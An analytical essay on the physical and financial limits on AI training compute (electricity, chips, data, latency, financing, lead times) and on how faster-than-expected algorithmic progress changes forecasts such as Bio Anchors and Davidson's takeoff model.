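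Developers who build abroad can find both energy and capital in the Gulf states. Almost 10 GW of data centres are planned in the Middle East, though most of the very large projects there are at an early stage. War is a risk. The IEA notes that data centres have been targets in recent conflicts, and Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Few other countries have enough electricity. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 GW is about 5% of average electricity demand in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and is now inviting applications for only 200 MW. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

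### Whether developers can buy their way past the limits

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 1.2 GW site at full power for a year costs about $0.9 billion, or roughly a tenth of the total annual cost if the site lasts five years. If the price of electricity doubled, AI computing would cost only about 9% more. Few other industries could afford to pay double as easily, so AI developers can usually outbid them for electricity and equipment.

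If a delay leaves $30 billion of hardware idle for one year of its five-year life, the owner loses about $6 billion of use, more than six times the annual electricity bill. A developer therefore has good reason to pay heavily for turbines that arrive early. Epoch AI expected power to become a larger part of the cost as chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. It thought that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips for a large run might cost 40% as much as the chips. That would still be affordable, although Epoch AI thought building more than about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

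By contrast, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity the most pressing limit on American computing capacity and argues that developers care most about how soon they can get power. A higher bid can move a developer up the queue for turbines, but it doesn't increase the number that factories can make this year or do much to shorten the decade it takes to approve and build a transmission line.

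A power shortage may not stop the largest training run, because only one developer needs to be near the front of the queue for power. It would do more to limit how many companies can train models on that scale, and how much power is left for experiments and for serving users. At Abilene, OpenAI planned 1.2 GW by 2026, and the site now has about 1.0 to 1.2 GW including cooling, so waiting for power has not delayed it much. Across all data centres, however, the IEA expects shortages of energy equipment and chips to hold back construction, so it has kept its central forecast close to that of 2025 despite a boom in investment.

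Local opposition to data centres is harder to overcome with money, because it often concerns noise, pollution or household bills. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion. At least 37 states offered tax breaks to data centres in late 2025, and the IEA thinks growing opposition could put such support at risk.

The evidence on household bills is mixed. In states with many data centres, such as Virginia, electricity prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, partly because a utility can spread the cost of an existing grid over more sales. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blamed the regional grid operator's flawed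 forecasts. A developer can offer to pay for new lines and power stations, but residents have little reason to accept if they expect to pay part of the cost themselves.

The IEA expects the physical shortages to ease after 2030, as manufacturers expand and grid operators catch up. Its projections for 2035 span a much wider range than those for 2030, and it thinks data centres could be using more electricity by then than in its central forecast.

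## Money, lead times and which constraint binds first

A developer needs data, chips and electricity, so whichever is scarcest limits the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's 2024 report combined its estimates of these three limits with a fourth, the time data takes to pass through a model and between chips. The report largely left open whether anyone would pay for the largest runs, and how much the wait for new power plants and chip factories would slow growth.

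### Combining the four limits

These are the largest training runs that Epoch AI thought each limit would allow by 2030, as 80% intervals.

| Limit | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Communication delays | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run has to fit within all four limits, so the combined forecast is lower than the separate ones. If a run had an independent 90% chance of fitting within each limit, its chance of fitting within all four would be 66%. Epoch AI assumed that some of the limits would rise together, because investors who pay for many more chips will probably pay for more power too. This makes the combined limit higher than it would be if the limits were independent.

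Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six years would bring them to the same figure. On this forecast, physical limits would not interrupt that growth before 2030.

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips, with communication delays last. It also thought power might be easier to expand than chip supply, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and has added generating capacity on this scale before. Data was the hardest to rank because its estimated range runs from below 2×10²⁹ FLOP to a thousand times that figure.

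### Why more chips cannot always shorten a run

During training, a developer divides the data into batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. The next batch has to wait for the adjusted parameters. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and the calculation of the adjustments then goes back through them in reverse. More chips can share the work at each step, but the steps still have to happen one after another. Epoch AI calls the resulting limit the latency wall:

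Minimum training time = t × L × D / B

Here t is the shortest time for a forward and backward pass through one layer, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the number of tokens per batch.

The main operation in each layer is matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's A100 chips, one multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips in a server takes another 9.2. A layer needs four multiplications in a row in each direction, or eight in total. Including the sharing, these take about 110 microseconds.

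Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed batches of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be the largest that OpenAI used for GPT-4. With 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters and 900 layers. Training it would take about 230 million batches, at about a tenth of a second each, and use 6×10³¹ FLOP.

In practice, the chips would also have to exchange results between servers. Epoch AI estimated that in a cluster of 300 million H100s, this would raise the delay to 400 microseconds per layer and lower the limit to 7×10³⁰ FLOP. At that delay, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take at least 26 days, so the latency wall is unlikely to matter by 2030. A run of 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon median in Bio Anchors, would take more than ten months. The minimum time rises about fourfold for every tenfold increase in FLOP,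 because larger models have more layers and train on more data.

Developers have limited room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI found that runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On that trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. Further growth in training compute would then have to come from more or faster chips.

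Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size each extra token contributes much less to training. Epoch AI speculated that this critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which would raise the latency wall about tenfold. The range in the table includes this assumption. Engineers could also connect servers more directly, put more chips in each server, or build models with fewer layers. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Nobody knows whether leaving those layers out from the start would work as well.

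A related problem, data movement, appears earlier. Another Epoch AI paper, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training*, found that above about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, current chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. Such a run would still be possible but would waste much of the cluster's capacity.

### Who pays for the computing

Epoch AI estimated that a cluster able to complete a 2×10²⁹ FLOP training run in three months would cost around $200 billion, or about half as much if the run took six months. If the chips last five years, the three-month run uses up a twentieth of their life, or about $10 billion of hardware.

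This smaller figure is the one to compare with Bio Anchors, where Cotra counted the cost of the computing used in a run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years, which gives nearly $6 billion in 2030. The run is therefore not vastly more expensive than she expected, but somebody has to finance the whole cluster before the run starts.

Developers' total spending on computing has grown much faster than Cotra assumed for a single run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

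Cotra capped spending on one run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which is now about $330 billion for the United States. Anthropic is spending at an annual rate of $40 billion, about an eighth of that. At its present growth rate, this spending would reach the cap in a year and a half, whereas Cotra expected that to happen in the 2040s. The comparison exaggerates how close the cap is, because Anthropic's budget also covers experiments and serving customers. Still, if spending keeps growing much faster than Cotra assumed, it will reach any ceiling much sooner.

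The ceiling could be higher than 1%. Cotra based it on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which, unlike data centres, earned no revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or 3% of American GDP. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a small part of their work would justify spending trillions. But companies have to invest before they know whether AI can do that work.

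The largest cloud companies account for most of this investment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said it was still too little to meet demand. The spending already takes up most of their operating profits, so for it to keep growing rapidly, profits would have to grow faster or the companies would have to borrow more.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers borrowed nearly $50 billion for one expansion. For the computing hardware, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the debt. If the payments stop, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt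 but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which would also be repaid last. Five data centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with Google guaranteeing some of the rent.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the expansion, so a developer can obtain far more computing than it could buy with its own money. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, the guarantees come from companies that also depend on AI. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as the chips lost value and Broadcom's sales declined.

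Falling share prices would also make raising money more expensive, but they would not cancel existing contracts. In Anthropic's case, lenders expect to release about $24 billion for chips by summer 2027. A lasting loss of confidence would therefore probably mostly affect computing due in 2028 or later.

### Lead times

Second and Ho (2025) argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that compute growth will slow even if investors remain willing to pay. In the essay, published by Epoch AI, they estimate how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

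| What the developer needs | Value of its computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

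Overall, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. This slows growth if investors want to see a return on one expansion before they pay for the next. They have good reason to want that, since a failed thousandfold expansion would be ruinously expensive.

Suppose a developer had $15 billion of computing in mid-2025, about as much as OpenAI, and triples it at each step. The first step takes 18 months, which matches OpenAI's recent growth of about 2.2 times a year. The table compares a developer whose later steps also take 18 months with one whose steps each take six months longer than the last. (A step here is slightly more than a tripling, so two steps make a factor of ten.)

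| Value of computing | Constant lead time | Growing lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $47 billion | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| $150 billion | Mid-2028 | Start of 2029 |
| $470 billion | Start of 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| $1.5 trillion | Mid-2031 | Mid-2034 |

By the last step, the second developer's growth has fallen from 2.2 to about 1.5 times a year. In a more pessimistic estimate by Second and Ho, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

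The argument depends on developers finishing one step before they order the next. If they overlap the orders, longer lead times need not slow growth, but investors then have to commit much more money based on a forecast. A company that expects its computing to grow 2.2 times a year and orders a factory four and a half years ahead has to plan for about 35 times its current computing.

Companies do overlap their orders to some extent. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the Anthropic deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 GW through 2028. Developers have also beaten some lead times, and Epoch AI found that they can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Second and Ho accept that the delay per tenfold increase may be smaller than they estimate. Their argument is more convincing for chip factories, which take longer to build than data centres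 and need a larger commitment.

Longer lead times mainly affect a developer's total computing capacity. The developer could keep enlarging its biggest training run for a year or two by giving that run a larger share of the capacity.

### How the forecast has fared since 2024

Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown faster than training compute must grow to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that this record capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year (about 2.3 to 5.1, allowing for errors in the estimates). Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in AI supercomputers*, had found growth of 2.5 times a year.

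| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| November 2027, planned | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028, planned | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2 was still the largest site in November 2026. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, when several big projects should bring the record for computing capacity at one site back close to the trend. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 18 million H100-equivalents for six months. If the record kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion opened, one site could have that many by mid-2029. A run that large may come later, because planned sites are more often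 late than early and developers don't always use a whole site for one run.

Outsiders know less about the training runs. The largest documented run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That was ahead of the 2024 forecast, which assumed fourfold annual growth and implied a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025 and 8×10²⁶ by mid-2026.

There are only informed guesses for 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total computing, that the company trained its Mythos model with about 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2×10²⁸ for those of 2028, and expects the 2028 models to be short of training data. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out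 that a few could have used far more.

The best current estimate of the largest training run is therefore about 10²⁷ FLOP, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. That would be close to the 2024 trend. Training compute would have to grow a little more than threefold a year from here to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's ranking of the limits has been less accurate, since chips and memory have been at least as scarce as power in 2026. But none of these shortages seems to have determined the size of the largest training run. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 10²⁸ FLOP in six months. If training Mythos took 10²⁷ FLOP, it used about a tenth of that capacity. Other uses for their chips have so far limited developers more than the shortages have.

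### Training models or running them

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI assumed that a developer could use 80% of its computing for one large training run. It reasoned that running last year's model takes about as much computing as training it did. If training compute quadruples every year, a developer needs four units to train the new model for every unit it uses to run the old one, so training takes 80% of the total.

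Customer demand has made that division look unrealistic. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company limited how much customers could use its models at busy times. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that sets aside chips for a larger training run now gives up revenue it could earn from them immediately.

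Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could produce. The estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the total computing power, running the open model Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, these chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. That falls to 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of an agent working through a large body of code. Longer inputs require more calculation, and the chips also have to reread the stored data for all earlier tokens each time they generate a new one.

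The estimates of demand are rougher. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet this demand for short inputs but perhaps not for long ones. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand would roughly triple relative to capacity each year. The comparison is imperfect because some of the demand may be for much smaller models, and better software lets the same chips serve more people. But rents for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, as one would expect if supply were falling behind.

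The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Its measure includes memory and communication between chips, which matter for running agents but are left out of a FLOP count. This faster growth lets developers meet a given demand with fewer chips and keep more for training. Even so, 4.6-fold growth would not keep up with a tenfold rise in demand.

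Leading developers can also take computing from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%. Their computing quadruples each year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips got cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, computing power would still grow for years,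 but much more slowly, as companies added new and better chips.

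## Progress from better algorithms

Shortages of data, chips and electricity are reasons to expect transformative AI later than was forecast in 2020 and 2021. The largest measured error in Bio Anchors is a reason to expect it sooner. Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed, so developers have needed far less computing for a given result than her model predicted.

### The rate Cotra assumed

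Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched the 2012 score of AlexNet, an early success of deep learning. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which means efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this to between 1.3 and 1.4 a year, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

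Ajeya Cotra knew her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes her as writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Alexander thinks AlexNet's score was too easy a target, because by 2019 researchers had found most of the ways to reach it with less compute, while harder tasks still left plenty of room for improvement.

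If the efficiency of algorithms grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, they become about 5 times as efficient in six years. If it grows by a factor of 3, a common estimate for language models, they become about 730 times as efficient. By 2026, the difference between the two rates was therefore equivalent to having more than 100 times as much training compute.

Cotra capped the total gain from better algorithms at between one and five orders of magnitude, and these caps look doubtful. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the gain would reach the lowest cap in about two years and the highest in ten and a half, so even the highest would hold only if progress stopped around 2031.

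### How researchers estimate the rate

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures improvements in algorithms by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same capability. This is difficult because new models usually combine better algorithms with more computing, and researchers have to separate the effects of the two.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates this progress with a statistical model of 230 language models. It predicts each model's loss from its size, training data and date, and attributes to algorithms the improvement that size and data do not explain. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Newer models in the data also tended to use more computing, so the method can easily attribute to algorithms improvements that came from scale. One later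 analysis suggested that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

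Capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a new model would score 0.297 higher than a year-old one trained with the same amount of computing. Matching the new model's score with the old algorithms would take about six times as much computing (e^(0.297/0.168)).

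The estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives a twentyfold gain. If extra computing helps less, algorithms must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 to 50 times a year, which includes the older estimate of about threefold.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
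|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of language models | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models at each date | 6 times (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms at each date | 9 times (3–40) |

Some estimates are higher still. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how much less computing later models need to match a once-leading model. A commenter objected that the result partly reflects how inefficient some of the leading models were. xAI's Grok 3, for example, is widely believed to have made up for weaker algorithms with a great deal of computing, which made it easy to match with much less. The figure is useful for predicting how soon smaller companies will catch up, but much less useful for measuring how fast the best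 methods are improving.

Other improvements hardly appear in the estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as clusters grow, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips as busy as before. If they succeed, an outsider sees a bigger training run but no algorithmic progress, even though the run would have been impossible without the engineers' work.

### What faster progress does to the forecasts

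In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors that includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. His model originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040, with effective compute growing 2.5 times a year before AI began to contribute much. In 2025 John Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's figures. Training compute had been growing four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute had been growing about 12 times a year. The update moved the predicted date of full automation to late 2034.

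Crox made a second change that mattered about as much. He estimated that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research, and used this to calculate how much additional effective compute full automation would require. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP, measured with the algorithms of 2022. With both changes, the model's date became late 2028. The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox acknowledged that it was hard to base on evidence.

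Continuing the recent growth in training compute beyond about 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve users. He therefore assumed that this growth would slow from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and that algorithmic progress would slow from threefold to 2.25-fold in the early 2030s.

| Scenario | Growth in computing and algorithms | Full automation |
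|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | Gradual slowdown | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | Computing slows to 1.5 times a year; algorithms improve 1.5 times a year throughout | About 2035 |

The scenarios also differ in how much AI could already automate and how much more computing the rest would take. Crox's overall estimate for full automation was about 2030. The aggressive scenario's date has almost passed without full automation. The conservative scenario is more relevant to supply limits, but even it reaches full automation before the original model's date of 2040, mainly because Crox assumed a lower computing requirement.

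Alexander came to a similar conclusion about Bio Anchors. He thinks Cotra was right about most things, including that progress would follow computing power, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. An increase of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the first rate and less than ten at the second.

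These figures differ from Crox's 2.5 and 12, partly because Alexander estimates that physical computing grew by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of four to five. (This 3.6 happens to match his figure for the effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected.) In both accounts, algorithms improved about threefold a year, while the forecasters had expected about 1.3-fold. That error explains roughly three quarters of the gap in Alexander's figures and a little over half in Crox's, where physical computing also grew about twice as fast as expected.

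Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. This overstates the effect of faster growth, since the growth figures alone moved the date only to 2034 in Crox's calculation. Alexander argues more convincingly that the choice of anchors mattered less than the growth rates. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

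He also credits Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with an early warning. Hobbhahn had expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that Cotra used single values for very uncertain rates. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress, her forecast would have given more weight to early dates.

### How much computing the 2026 models used

Anthropic published a more direct sign of algorithmic progress in December 2026. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN notes that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan explains this by attributing most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms.

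GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2–3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, by outside estimates. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from there, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the first half of 2024 and reached about 2–3×10²⁷ by mid-2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than a twentieth of the compute implied by that growth rate.

Even if physical compute grew slowly, new models could still be far ahead of GPT-4 in effective compute. Suppose a 2026 model used 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the lower estimate of GPT-4's total. Three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would raise its effective compute to about 135 times GPT-4's, and progress at sixfold a year would raise it to more than 1,000 times. Fourfold annual growth in physical compute alone would have produced a 64-fold increase over the same period.

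The comparison does not show that the largest training runs have stopped growing, because "most" models include small, cheap ones and the path describes only the biggest run at each date. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but he halved his estimate for some of the Opus 4 models, from the work of about 50,000 H100s to that of 25,000. He also suggests that one of these Opus models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its own FLOP count would leave out much of the computing that made it good. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimates for the same reason.

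Anthropic also has an interest in the argument. Several American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which models need extra safety measures, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company has been calling for a lower one since June. This is a reason to examine Anthropic's interpretation closely, but not to doubt the figure itself.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, the size of the largest possible training run matters much less than Bio Anchors assumed. But he also says computing is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

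### Experiments and the supply of computing

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 1% of the computation that Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in six months. The rest would be available for experiments, customers and other uses, so a shortage of chips or power could slow the search for better algorithms long before it limited the final run.

How much a computing shortage would slow the search for better algorithms depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Davidson's model treats researchers and computing as a combined input, and each doubling of that input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. To get a threefold efficiency gain each year, Crox had to assume that the input grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. If the input grew by a factor of only 1.5, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year, close to the rate Hernandez and Brown found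 for image classifiers.

AI could add research labour faster than companies can hire people, but labour is only one of the inputs to research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading developer 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only some of the work, and researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The essay attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, so anything that slows experiments affects the larger share of progress.

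### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms also need large training runs before they show much benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern improvements from small language models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. Most changes saved less than half of the computing. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap.

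They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimated by extrapolation that the advantage would be about 350 times at about 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023.

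| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated saving in computing |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and text (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,400 times |

This total comes to a gain of 2.1 times a year. The 2024 paper's total for roughly the same period was 22,000 times. Nearly 90% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, both of which help more as training runs grow. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress might amount to a gain of only about 20 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy or chips could also substantially slow algorithmic progress and stop researchers from noticing good ideas whose benefits appear only at larger scales.

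The main weakness of this result is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest had about 29 million parameters, so the transformer's advantage at 10²² FLOP depends heavily on how well an LSTM would have performed at an untested size. The experiments also cover only methods up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithms depend on scale but thinks the effect on recent estimates is small, because companies probably compare each new model with its predecessor, which used only a few times less compute, rather than with an LSTM from 2012. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had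 tested the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain.

On those numbers, most of a year's progress would still happen even if training runs stopped growing entirely. But the numbers are made up, and Davidson is guessing at how companies do the calculation. He asks them to publish how new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would settle much of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt that another advance as large as the transformer would show its full value without larger runs, but Davidson's argument is a reason to think smaller improvements could continue.

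### Better data counted as better algorithms

Researchers usually include better training data in their estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explicitly includes both better data and better training techniques. A developer that filters its text more carefully can reach the same capability with less computing, and the estimates do not separate this gain from the gain due to a better network design.

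Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although its creators reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Data may therefore have become more important recently, as developers learned to select and rewrite text.

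Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. An estimate based on capability would count much of that improvement as algorithmic, although the improvement also depended on the tasks Anthropic used for training. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If good text and environments became scarce, measured algorithmic progress would probably also slow, even if researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate.

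## What the constraints do to the forecast after 2040

A shortage that slowed the growth of computing for a few years would affect the later part of the forecast very differently from one that stopped it for decades. In Epoch AI's summary of Bio Anchors, the probability of transformative AI is 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, so 31 percentage points fall between those dates.

A delay tends to increase the 31 points that the forecast places between 2050 and 2100. The forecast gains about two points a year between 2030 and 2050, but only about 0.6 a year after that. At those average rates, a five-year delay to every date would move about ten points from before 2050 to after it, and only about three past 2100. The superforecasters' slower growth rates had a similar effect, adding nine points to that half-century. Only their most pessimistic inputs reduced the figure, to 24 points. A limit would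 have to hold for decades to remove most of the 31 points.

### Where the 31 points come from

The published totals don't show how much each anchor contributes, but a simple reconstruction can estimate this roughly. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the medians to the levels in the table by 2100, and at her rates nearly all of that reduction happens before 2050. With the largest affordable run set at 6×10³¹ FLOP in 2050 and 8×10³⁵ in 2100, the reconstruction reproduces both totals.

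| Anchor | Median FLOP after better algorithms | Weight | Points by 2050 | Points added 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁶ | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Short horizon | 3×10²⁹ | 20% | 15 | 4 |
| Genome | 3×10³⁰ | 10% | 7 | 3 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10³¹ | 30% | 16 | 12 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁴ | 15% | 3 | 8 |
| Evolution | 10³⁶ | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| Total | – | 90% | 47 | 31 |

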